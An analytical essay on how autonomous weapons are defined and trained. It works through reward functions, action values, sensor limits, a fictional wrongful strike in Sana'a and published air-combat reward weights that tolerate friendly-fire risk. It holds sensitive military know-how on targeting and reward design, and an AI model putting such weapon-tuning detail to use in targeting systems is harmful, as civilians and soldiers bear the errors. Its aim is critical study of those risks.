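# Can a fast autonomous weapon learn what a bad outcome is? How values are encoded in combat AI

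## What fast autonomous weapons are and how they learn

An autonomous weapon picks a target and attacks it without a person choosing that target at the time. Armed forces have used some kinds for decades, including missiles that home in on enemy radars and guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Some have to act within seconds, faster than a person can look, think and press a button. For most of their history, engineers wrote the rules for these weapons by hand. Developers now train parts of some newer ones by machine learning, in which a program uses examples or a score to adjust itself until it behaves close to the way they want.

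### The definition

The usual reference for defining autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override is still autonomous if it needs no further input to carry on. Selecting a target means picking out a particular one, such as a specific formation of tanks. If an operator sends a weapon after any tank of a certain model, the weapon that then finds and hits one is autonomous, because the operator didn't select that tank.

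*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that this definition is too broad to be very useful, because it includes missile interceptors, landmines and, read literally, combat dogs. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead argues that the definition should be broader, covering the targeting software as well as the drone that carries out the strike.

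It is unclear whether the department has reissued the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, of 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary's current title) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July that the definitions needed only an update. Lundgren and Wood's draft of 3 November still quotes the 2023 wording as the department's own. That is decent evidence, though not proof, that no new definition had appeared by then, but an update could have left the definition unchanged.

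In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. By September, a UN expert group had one for lethal systems that largely follows the American one. The November conference in Geneva then gave the group two more years of talks, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported, without settling whether the result will be binding.

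### Engagements that leave only seconds

In a time-critical engagement, a person or machine must decide whether to fire within seconds or less. Three cases come up often. The times below are distance divided by speed, using round numbers, so they are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

The oldest fast autonomous weapons are those used for close-in defence against missiles. The curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming the waves from a ship's radar until it is perhaps 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile then takes about 80 seconds to hit the ship. At 800 metres a second it takes about 30. A last-ditch gun that can hit only within 2 kilometres has roughly seven seconds against the slower missile and two and a half against the faster one. An officer can do something useful in 80 seconds, but two and a half seconds is too short for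 that, so the decision has to be built into the machine beforehand.

Drones are much slower, but a swarm leaves the defender little time to deal with each one. If a small drone flying at 30 metres a second is spotted 1.5 kilometres away, the defender has 50 seconds to stop it. If 25 arrive together and there is only one gun, it has two seconds for each drone, including the time needed to turn the barrel. Small drones can also look like birds to a sensor, and over a town, missed rounds and wreckage can fall on people.

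In a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, two fighters flying head-on at 250 metres a second each will cross the last kilometre between them in two seconds, and the chance to fire a gun lasts a fraction of that. Manoeuvring is a larger part of the problem than firing. The aircraft has to decide how to turn, climb and throttle many times a second, and each choice narrows what it can do next. The harm from a bad decision may only become clear ten seconds later, when the opponent is behind the aircraft.

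US policy reviews some of these weapons more strictly than others. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they engage materiel, not people. Ordinary missile defence and most drone defence qualify for the waiver. An uncrewed fighter sent to hunt other aircraft is hard to describe as local defence, so on a plain reading it would need the full review.

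*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that making an autonomous weapon fast is the easy part. Ramos, a former Army Ranger who led a platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that such weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouched by a road may be playing or planting a bomb. Missile defence at sea and air combat fit the conditions he accepts, but drone defence over a city fits them less well. His main evidence is his own mistake in 2009, when his snipers, machine-gun team and radio intercepts all agreed, he authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. This example doesn't obviously favour human judgement, and Ramos grants that software flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting the software decide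 whether to fire.

### Which parts learn

"The weapon decides" covers several functions that engineers usually build separately: detecting an object, classifying it, choosing which object to attack, manoeuvring (or steering a missile, or aiming a barrel) and firing. Each has a traditional hand-written version, and machine learning is used far more in some than in others.

| Job | Usual hand-written form | Learned form |
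|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A threshold on the strength of a radar or heat signal | Networks that find objects in camera images |
| Classifying | Rules on speed, height, heading and radio identification | Classifiers trained on labelled images or radar returns |
| Choosing | A ranking, for instance by time to impact | Visual target-picking in some drones; learned rankings, mostly in research |
| Manoeuvring | Formulas that steer towards a predicted meeting point | Policies trained in simulated air combat |
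| Firing | Limits on range and angle, arming switches, no-fire sectors | Uncommon; some air-combat research hands over the trigger |

Many autonomous weapons do not learn. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional ones as "typically rule-based and non-adaptive". Its example is the Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it) that uses simple and predictable tracking functions to seek out radars. Lundgren and Wood point out that an autonomous weapon can even be purely mechanical. A landmine meets the wording of the 2023 definition, although the directive exempts mines.

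A weapon can also rely heavily on machine learning without being autonomous. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when an operator chooses the target, even if software finds, tracks, identifies and prioritises targets and times the shot. This is one reason Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that regulators instead ask whether machine learning is necessary to the system's function, brings risks of its own, and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. These criteria would exclude a Harpy but could include a program that only recommends targets to a commander.

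A recent strike may show how learned software classifies and chooses targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which cites a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then appears to have picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks, by visual recognition. The investigators worked from wreckage, so some doubt remains. If they are right, the recogniser may have worked perfectly, because software that finds propane tanks in an image doesn't take account of the people beside them unless somebody builds that in.

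### Learning from labels, learning from scores

Most learned classifiers are trained on labelled examples, which is called supervised learning. For example, to train a household cleaning robot to avoid electric cables, people collect thousands of photographs of floors and label each one "cable" or "no cable". The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers. For each photograph, it makes a prediction, compares it with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, it can give a new photograph a score, such as 0.93 for "cable". The labels are the program's only information about what to avoid, and they don't record why cables matter or that running over a live one is worse than running over a sock.

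In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, using a score instead of labeled right answers. At each step, it observes a situation (the *state*) and takes an *action*. The *reward function*, a formula written by the developers, then returns a number (the *reward*). The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

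Suppose the same robot is nearly out of battery and one room is still dirty. It can clean the room now, for a reward of 5, but then there is an even chance that it runs flat two steps later on the way home, for a reward of −20. Or it can go and charge first, and clean the room three steps from now for the same 5, with no risk. To compare the two, reinforcement learning uses the *action value*, the estimated total future reward that follows from taking an action in a given state:

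Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The symbol γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9:

- Clean now: 5 + 0.9² × (0.5 × −20) = 5 − 8.1 = −3.1
- Charge first: 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 3.6

Charging first has the higher value. If a developer sets γ to 0.5 and changes nothing else, cleaning now is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and charging first is worth about 0.6, so the robot cleans the room and strands itself half the time. The harm is as large and as likely as before, but because it is two steps away, it now counts for only a quarter of its full value.

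The program has to learn these values. In Q-learning, one common method, every estimate can start at zero. After each step, the program moves its old estimate a little towards a new one, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the best action value in the state it has reached. A penalty therefore gradually lowers the estimates for earlier steps too. The estimate for the last stretch home on an empty battery settles near −10, because half the attempts end in −20. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the step before it settles near −9, and over many repetitions the estimate for choosing to clean now falls to −3.1. The robot has to run out of power many times to learn this, so developers of combat policies train them in simulators, where a crash damages nothing.

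### Trained first, then frozen

Developers normally fix the learned numbers when training ends and leave them unchanged while the weapon is in use. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to alter its own program in use could almost certainly not go through the testing that a military needs before fielding it, and lawyers reviewing it would also be assessing a program that could change. The 2023 directive is another reason to keep the numbers fixed, because after initial operational testing, engineers must test any further change to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. A substantial change to the algorithms can also send an approved weapon back to the senior officials. The directive requires that engineers can reprogram the system quickly when it misbehaves, but people make those changes between uses, so this doesn't involve the weapon learning during a fight.

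In use, a frozen policy takes in sensor readings, runs them through a fixed calculation and puts out an action, often within milliseconds. Any weighing of outcomes usually happened during training, perhaps months earlier and against simulated opponents. Many methods train a separate estimator of future reward to guide the policy. If developers leave the estimator out of the finished weapon, the weapon keeps the behavior that the estimates shaped but can no longer make the estimates. Some systems also search a few moves ahead while they run, but they score the outcomes they find by a standard that somebody fixed beforehand.

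### Where the person stands

A weapon with a *human in the loop* needs a person to approve each engagement, while one with a *human on the loop* proceeds by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Neither is an agreed legal category, as Outlook India notes, and one weapon may switch between them during a mission. The directive's rough equivalents are the semi-autonomous weapon and the operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not, as is commonly believed, a human in the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

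At two seconds per drone, a person on the loop can switch the gun off but can hardly judge each shot, so most of the judgment has to be built into the weapon before anyone turns it on. The Department of Defense calls the outcome it wants to avoid an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department wants to keep this risk at an acceptable level rather than minimize it, which a weapon could do by never firing. That standard is reasonable for a ship's gun, but the gun has no access to a commander's intent, only to thresholds, labels, rewards and limits that engineers chose on the commander's behalf. The open questions are whether a system built from those can represent a bad outcome well enough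 to avoid it in the seconds available, and who decided what counts as bad.

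## What it would mean for a weapon to know that an option is bad

The designers of a gun that defends a town against drones might want it never to fire at an air ambulance. They might also want it to avoid dropping wreckage on people, as far as it can while still stopping the drones. Firing at the air ambulance is a *bad option*, an act the designers rule out whatever its consequences. Wreckage landing on people is a *bad consequence*, an outcome to avoid. Its likelihood and severity can vary, and someone may have to weigh it against the damage a drone would do if it got through.

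Action values are better suited to weighing consequences than to ruling out acts, because a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty in a total. If the designers score hitting the air ambulance at −50, and the same burst would stop drones worth +60, firing scores 10 points higher than holding fire. To exclude the act, they have to remove it from the options before the weapon compares them. Dargasz (2025) makes the philosophical version of this point in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, arguing that scoring outcomes with numbers fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong.

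A list of excluded acts is only useful if somebody thinks of every act that belongs on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller, a US Marine officer, imagines a "Surrender Bot", a robot with a powerful laser that learns whatever works best at making enemy soldiers surrender. It might learn to shoot the weapons out of their hands, or to slice small pieces off their bodies. Schuller argues that unless a hard rule forbids an act, designers must assume that the machine may use it. A penalty on suffering would cover acts that nobody thought of, but somebody would have to express suffering as a number, which he doubts is feasible any time soon. He accepts "do not kill more than five civilians" as a goal that a machine could use, provided that it can tell who is a civilian, but rejects "do the right thing" because it includes nothing to count.

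### Four things that "knowing" could mean

Saying that the gun "knows" a shot is bad could mean that it has any of four abilities, each more demanding than the last.

In the least demanding sense, a weapon knows that an option is bad if it has learned a low action value for it. After enough penalties in training, the estimate for firing over a crowded market square falls to, say, −8, while the estimate for holding fire stays at 0. The behavioural evidence is that the gun holds fire in situations like those where it was penalised. The −8 does not record what went wrong, and injured shoppers, wasted ammunition or an overheated barrel could all have produced it.

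An explicit prediction of the harm is more informative. Before each shot, a separate output of the system forecasts injuries from wreckage. Engineers can check these forecasts against events in a simulator. If the forecasts are accurate, a hundred shots with a forecast of 0.4 injuries each should injure about forty people. Engineers can also double the weight on injuries without retraining the forecaster, and the gun should then fire fewer of the shots with high forecasts.

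Such a forecast can be accurate for a bad reason. If every crowd in training stood in the market square, the forecaster may have learned that shots over the square injure people, which is true only until the market moves to the next street. A forecaster that had learned the cause (wreckage drifts downwind and lands on whoever is below) would stay accurate when circumstances changed. Engineers can test which of these a forecaster has learned by changing one thing at a time, first emptying the square without altering the buildings, then putting the crowd in a car park. The predicted injuries should depend on where the people are. Learning the cause matters most under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those in training.

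The most demanding ability is understanding why the harm matters. Suppose a shot would hit nobody but would cut the power line to a hospital, and no designer ever thought about power lines. A person who understands why injured shoppers matter would see that this matters too without being told. A system with the same understanding should extend its caution to harms that nobody scored, and should flag an order that follows the wording of its rules but defeats their purpose. This behaviour wouldn't fully settle whether the system understands, because a broad enough predictor might do the same. Schuller thinks a machine can't have this understanding, because an AI values its goals no more than a sewing machine values the clothes. Even if he is right, a machine could still have the other three abilities.

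### What training has to contain

A system can learn from rewards that an outcome is bad only if the outcome occurs in training, somebody scores it, and the system's sensors can detect its causes.

If the simulator has no pedestrians, wreckage never lands on one, so that harm never lowers the estimated value of any option. Rare harms are nearly as difficult to learn. If one shot in a thousand injures someone, a run of 500 training shots has about a 61% chance of including no injuries.

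If the reward function counts only drones, a weapon trained in a simulator where wreckage can hit pedestrians learns the same action values as it would if the street were empty.

Learned systems apply their estimates to similar situations, so a particular harm does not always have to occur in training. A network that has learned to hold fire near buses may also hold fire near a coach, even if its training included no coaches. This helps when the things the network treats as similar are also similar in the ways that matter for the decision to fire.

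A hand-written ban on shooting down air ambulances doesn't have to meet two of the conditions, because nobody has to simulate a shootdown or set a penalty for it. But the weapon's sensors still have to distinguish an air ambulance from other aircraft. If its radar return looks like a cargo drone's, the ban doesn't take effect.

### Two trucks that look the same

The condition about sensors is the hardest to get around. In a simple example, some trucks on a road carry ammunition and others carry civilians, but the weapon's sensors return identical readings for both. The designers have done everything else properly. Civilian trucks appear in training, and the reward function gives +10 for destroying an ammunition truck, −100 for destroying a civilian one, and 0 for holding fire.

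The policy can respond only to what the sensors report, which is "truck". So training produces one value for firing at a truck, and that value is an average over both kinds. If 5% of the trucks carry civilians:

Q(truck, fire) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

Since 4.5 is more than 0, the weapon learns to fire at every truck, including the civilian ones. This result depends on how common civilian trucks are.

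| Trucks carrying civilians | Value of firing | What the weapon learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | Fire at both kinds |
| 5% | 4.5 | Fire at both kinds |
| 1 in 11 (about 9%) | 0 | No preference |
| 20% | −12 | Hold fire at both kinds |

No row shows the weapon firing at one kind of truck and sparing the other. More training doesn't help, because it only makes the average more exact. A bigger penalty doesn't help either. At −1,000 per civilian truck, with 5% of trucks carrying civilians, firing is worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so the weapon lets every truck through, including those carrying ammunition. That may be the better policy, but the weapon has still learned nothing about which trucks carry civilians.

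An explicit forecast would be of limited use here. It would give each truck a 5% chance of civilians, which would be correct over a thousand trucks. If a nearby town then evacuates and the civilian share rises to 30%, firing is worth 7 − 30 = −23, but a frozen policy keeps acting as though it were worth 4.5.

A better sensor helps, even if it is still mediocre. Suppose a heat camera shows a warm cargo area on 90% of civilian trucks and 10% of ammunition trucks, perhaps because some ammunition trucks also carry soldiers. Out of 1,000 trucks at the original 5% share, 140 look warm. Of these, 45 carry civilians, and firing at a warm truck is worth about −25. Only 5 of the other 860 carry civilians, and firing at one of the 860 is worth about +9.4. The weapon now learns not to fire at warm trucks. It hits 5 civilian trucks instead of 50, and lets 95 ammunition trucks go.

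Waiting for a closer look can serve the same purpose if there is time. If a few more seconds would reveal the load for certain, waiting is worth 9.5 minus the penalty for delay, so the weapon learns to wait when that penalty is less than 5. In a time-critical engagement, the penalty may well be larger.

Schuller's example of a weapon that could work is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines, where few such mix-ups are possible. It combines sound and signals into a percentage of certainty and attacks above a cutoff that people have set. With the truck rewards, that cutoff would be about 91%. Few civilians travel at that depth, so an error is unlikely to kill any. He thinks distinction on land is the same yes-or-no question with much more clutter, and that the technology available when he wrote could not handle it.

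### The suspected sniper's house

*Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) illustrates this with an invented case. A lieutenant in Sana'a has lost several men to snipers. He orders an autonomous weapon to accompany a squad and strike any sniper nest it detects, an order he has given before without trouble. This weapon was previously used in the Caucasus, where snipers often hid in houses with certain features. It detects those features in a nearby house and fires a rocket-propelled grenade. The house contains no sniper, and the grenade kills the ten civilians inside.

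Soldiers who knew the area would have doubted that a sniper was in that house. When patrols pass, the sun's glare off a nearby glass building spoils the view from that side of the street, so a sniper would gain little by being there. Nobody had programmed the weapon to account for glare.

Action values fail here in the same way as with the trucks. The weapon had one estimate for houses of that type, averaged over a different war. A heavy penalty for dead civilians might not have changed that estimate, since such houses in the Caucasus did tend to contain snipers. An explicit forecast ("sniper very likely, civilians unlikely") would also have been wrong. But a soldier who saw it might have had time to object, because the weapon didn't have to fire within seconds in this scenario.

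The weapon could not make predictions that stayed right when circumstances changed. House features predicted snipers in the Caucasus, presumably because they went along with a clear view of the street. A model based on lines of sight could have given the right answer in Sana'a, but only if its inputs included glare. The weapon's camera may have recorded the glare, but the weapon did not connect it to where a sniper would choose to sit.

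Understanding why the harm matters probably would not have saved the ten people by itself. A conscientious soldier who had arrived that morning and knew nothing about the glare might also have fired, and Ramos's Rangers made a comparable mistake in 2009 with people judging at every step. The best argument that it would have saved them is that someone who feels how terrible ten deaths would be checks again before firing into a house. But designers can get some of that caution by rewarding the weapon for waiting.

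Scherer wrote the case to make a legal point. A commander is responsible for an unlawful attack if he knew or should have known about it in advance, and every officer in this chain had used the weapon without incident. Scherer also assumes that each unit keeps learning in the field, so an officer would need to know what that particular unit had learned. Freezing the weapon's learning removes that problem because every copy then behaves alike. But a frozen weapon trained on records from the Caucasus would still fire on the house, and so would all its copies.

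### The argument that a machine does not act for reasons

Some philosophers think a weapon could get all of its facts right and still lack something that a decision to kill requires. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published the best-known version of this view in 2015, in two linked arguments.

One of them concerns rules. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the argument that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can write moral judgment down as a complete list of principles, and they can't. The philosopher John McDowell gave the classic support for the claim that they can't, arguing that however carefully somebody drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The article treats this as plausible but disputes that a machine needs such a list. With machine learning, developers supply sample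 cases and the program works out its own regularities, so nobody has to write the principles down. That objection is fair, but the sample cases still have to contain the facts that matter, which they didn't in Sana'a.

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) explains why the list is so hard to write. A computer command pairs a definite condition with a definite action. A rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless cases that nobody has spelled out, and the laws of war lie somewhere in between. Schieman, who teaches at West Point, considers a machine that could follow such rules a very ambitious but not impossible goal.

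The other argument doesn't depend on rules at all. Step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war must do so for the right reasons. Choosing a lawful target is not enough.
2. To act for a reason is to take some fact, such as the presence of children in a house, to count for or against an act, and to act because of it.
3. A machine can't take anything to count for or against an act. It only calculates.
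4. So a machine never kills for the right reasons, even if it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would pick.

Much of the support for the opening premise comes from an analogy with a soldier who obeys every law of war but cannot be moved by moral considerations. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expect most people to be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. The premise about machines relies on accounts of what it means to treat something as a reason, which usually involve a belief or similar attitude. They hold that a computer has no such attitudes.

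How much follows from this argument is disputed. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, reads it as concluding that using these weapons is wrong even when their decisions are as good as a human's, and calls it unsound. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that there is a strong reason against such weapons, which a large enough drop in mistakes could outweigh. They also grant that a landmine able to distinguish soldiers from civilians would be better than an ordinary one in that respect.

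Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes machines that act autonomously from machines that have autonomy. A weapon that acts autonomously stays within the limits of its programming, however much it has learned, so it is not a full moral agent. Its operators remain responsible for acts that they can neither control nor reasonably predict. A machine with autonomy could reflect on its instructions and reject them. If Bellaby is right that no army could rely on such a machine, giving a weapon autonomy would make it useless as a weapon. That conclusion seems too strong, because soldiers can also refuse orders and armies still rely on them.

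The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) that moral agency exists only among humans, who can hold one another to account. A moral agent has to accept that others may fairly blame it, and in her view AI can't do this because it understands nothing. Schwarz also objects that several defenders of these weapons treat the psychological injury to the soldier who kills as the problem to solve and hardly consider the person who dies.

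### Reliable conduct, and whether it needs reasons

The obvious reply is that a civilian gains nothing from the motives of whoever is aiming. Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates this with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment, but slow and fallible in the field, picks a wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, the soldier picks 200 wrong targets and the machine picks 50, and it is hard to justify the extra 150 to the people targeted. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* accordingly sets the standard at doing better than the average human soldier. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers behind the original argument, admit with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much, morally,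 whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

But a 5% error rate describes only the situations in which somebody measured it. The weapon in Sana'a had a clean record until it operated on a street where that record didn't apply. Schieman observes that soldiers who break the laws of war nearly always understand what those laws require. Soldiers can apply that understanding to cases their instructors never mentioned, such as the hospital's power line. So a weapon may need this kind of understanding, which the reply treats as optional, to be reliable in new situations. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly claims that an AI both generally capable and good would have to make its own moral judgments. That claim has less force for a gun with one job, which is a much narrower machine.

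How much less depends on how often the weapon meets unfamiliar situations. If it errs 5% of the time in familiar situations and 40% in unfamiliar ones, while the soldier errs 20% of the time in both, the weapon errs less often overall unless more than about 43% of its engagements are unfamiliar. That share should be small over open ocean but could be large in a city that changes hands every week.

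The philosopher Susanne Burri has proposed keeping the machine's share of the moral judgement small. In a passage that *A case for "killer robots"* quotes, she argues that these machines needn't be sophisticated moral thinkers if a conscientious officer sends them only where they can recognise when killing is permissible. This is the most practical answer, and missile defence at sea already works much like this. But the officer has to notice when a place has become unfamiliar. The lieutenant in Sana'a had given the same order many times, and nothing warned him that this street was different.

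Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "reason". A reason can be a fact that counts for or against firing, such as the glare or the people inside the house. It can also be a motive that leads somebody to act. The rejoinder about new situations depends only on the first meaning, because a weapon that tracked the right facts would stay reliable whether or not it cared about them. The argument made by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser depends on the second, and a machine's error rate is not evidence of whether it has motives, so neither side's best evidence persuades the other.

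### Agents that learn reasons from feedback

In a master's thesis, Dargasz tries to build reasons, in the sense of facts that count for or against an action, into reinforcement learning. The agent, which has nothing to do with weapons, delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world where people wander about. It can knock people into the river by colliding with them, and some fall in by themselves. Anyone in the water drowns unless the agent rescues them.

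At first the agent may deliver its package while somebody drowns. A "moral judge" then tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent stores a rule linking that fact to that duty. It can learn another rule linking a person on the bridge to a duty not to push them off, and further feedback teaches it which duty takes priority when it can't fulfil both. Separate components carry out the duties. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions, can handle the duty not to push. Rescuing someone takes a sequence of moves, which the agent learns by reinforcement learning. In the first tests the agent learned reasons this way and acted on them, though the judge was a simple rule-based program standing in for human feedback.

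Such a rule is attractive for a weapon because it applies wherever the fact it depends on holds. A rule about people in the water isn't tied to one bridge, as an action value might be. People can also read the rule and dispute it, which they can't do with an action value of −8. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that because military robots will certainly make mistakes, engineers should want them to interpret human blame and respond to it.

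The rules are not absolute, because one duty can outrank another. An agent that has learned to put rescue first may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning, which Dargasz considers arguably sound reasoning. To make pushing a bad option in the strict sense, designers would have to prevent any other duty from outranking the duty not to push. The thesis also discusses the criticism that this kind of reasoning neglects consequences and their likelihood, which action values handle well.

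The method still depends on the three conditions. Someone has to be drowning, at least in simulation, before the judge can comment. The judge then has to notice and object, and the agent has to detect that a person is in the water. A weapon could learn from the same kind of feedback that civilians in a truck are a reason to hold fire, but it would still fire at both trucks if its sensors could not tell them apart.

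## How a reward function prices harm in air-combat training

The rewards of +10 and −100 in the truck example were made up. Researchers who train simulated fighter aircraft often publish the rewards they use, so anyone can work out which outcomes a policy trained on them should trade for others.

Only the ratios between rewards affect the system's choices. Doubling both numbers in the truck example, to +20 and −200, would double every action value and leave every choice the same. With either pair of numbers, the penalty for one civilian truck cancels out the reward for ten ammunition trucks.

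### Weights in a simulated dogfight

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated fighter aircraft to fight each other at close range. The researchers work at a Swiss AI institute and at Armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement agency. They wanted to explore tactics cheaply and safely, and did not build software for a real aircraft. In their simulator, every aircraft flies at the same altitude and has a cannon that covers a cone ahead of it. A burst has a 70% or 85% chance of destroying an aircraft in the cone, including a teammate, depending on which type of aircraft fires.

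The policy for attacking, which the researchers call the fight policy, learns from four rewards.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Destroying an opponent | +1 to +2 |
| Losing its own aircraft to an opponent | −2 |
| Destroying a friendly aircraft | −2 |
| Leaving the map | −5 |

The reward for a kill is larger when the aircraft attacks from behind. It also depends on how much ammunition is left, which the researchers included to encourage efficiency. But the formula as printed gives a larger reward when less ammunition is left, which would encourage waste. This may be a misprint.

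Ignoring discounting, one aircraft's total for a fight adds up like this:

| What the aircraft does | Total |
|---|---|
| Destroys one opponent and one friendly | −1 to 0 |
| Destroys two opponents and one friendly | 0 to +2 |
| Destroys two opponents, then leaves the map | −3 to −1 |

The researchers wanted the penalty for a friendly kill, or for losing the aircraft, to outweigh the reward for a kill. They also thought it would be counterproductive if kills and failures together added up to a positive total. The weights prevent this when the aircraft makes one kill, but usually not when it makes two. The training fights were two against two, so an aircraft that shot down both opponents and its only teammate would finish with a total between 0 and +2. The researchers would also have counted that fight as a win, because they define a win as the destruction of all opponents.

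Leaving the map has the largest penalty because it may happen less often than the other failures, and the researchers still wanted it to have a significant effect on training. For example, they wanted an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary to end with a negative total reward. The penalty achieves this, but it is also two and a half times the penalty for shooting down a teammate.

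The weights also determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a burst will destroy either an opponent or a teammate, the chance that it will be the teammate is p, and holding fire is worth 0. With the smallest kill reward, firing is worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−2) = 1 − 3p

The expected reward is above 0 whenever p, the chance of killing a colleague, is less than a third. With the largest kill reward, the limit rises to a half. Rewards of +1 and −2 make a 30% chance of killing a colleague acceptable, although nobody on the team decided that it was.

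### Making friendly fire cost more

The team also tried a larger penalty for hitting a teammate. In the original version, only the aircraft that fired lost 2 points. In the new version, the aircraft it hit also lost 2, so the pair lost 4 points per incident. This penalised flying into a teammate's line of fire as well as shooting without a clear one.

In 1,000 simulated fights, friendly fire became less common, but kills fell slightly and draws rose noticeably. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance" and preferred the original weights. That preference is a value judgement, because it treats a lost teammate as acceptable if enough wins come with it. The judgement is harmless in a simulator, but an air force with crews in those aircraft might prefer more draws to more friendly fire.

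In another version, each aircraft received half of its teammates' rewards on top of its own. This version gave the worst results of the three, although sharing rewards might be expected to encourage teamwork. The aircraft type with rockets scored better in training and the type without them scored worse, possibly because an aircraft could earn points from its teammates' fighting.

### The commander's missing penalty

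A separate policy, the commander, tells each aircraft whether to escape or which of the two nearest opponents to attack. Its reward is +1 for a kill, −1 for a lost aircraft and −2 for an aircraft that leaves the map. It also receives +0.1 for some well-timed orders and −0.1 for some pointless ones. The commander's reward function has no penalty for friendly kills.

The researchers mention that the commander's reward has no separate penalty for friendly fire, but they don't explain why. They may have thought it unnecessary because they had already trained the fight policy with such a penalty and then frozen it. But the commander decides who attacks whom, so it can send two aircraft into the same area, where one may shoot the other. This can happen in training, and the commander has relevant information because its inputs include the positions of the two nearest friendly aircraft.

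### No civilians, and no doubt about who is who

The Swiss simulator contains only two teams of aircraft, with no airliners and nobody on the ground for wreckage to hit. The researchers also assume perfect information, so the policies receive exact positions and never mistake a friend for an enemy. The friendly-fire results therefore reflect bad trades and friendly aircraft in the line of fire, and don't measure how often a policy would shoot down an aircraft it had misidentified.

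Other dogfight simulators also contain little besides the aircraft and their weapons. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on 13 inputs, all describing the two aircraft or the missile one of them carries.

Leaving civilians out of a study of tactics is reasonable, but it means the reward function gives no weight to harming them, as with the gun whose reward function counted only drones.

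### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the contest was meant to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The winning program, from the contractor Heron Systems, also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. Lockheed Martin's program came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain how they trained it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*.

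In the contest, an aircraft did damage by keeping its nose pointed almost exactly at its opponent from 500 to 3,000 feet away, rather than by firing bullets. It did more damage at closer range. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost. Lockheed's program had three flying policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second.

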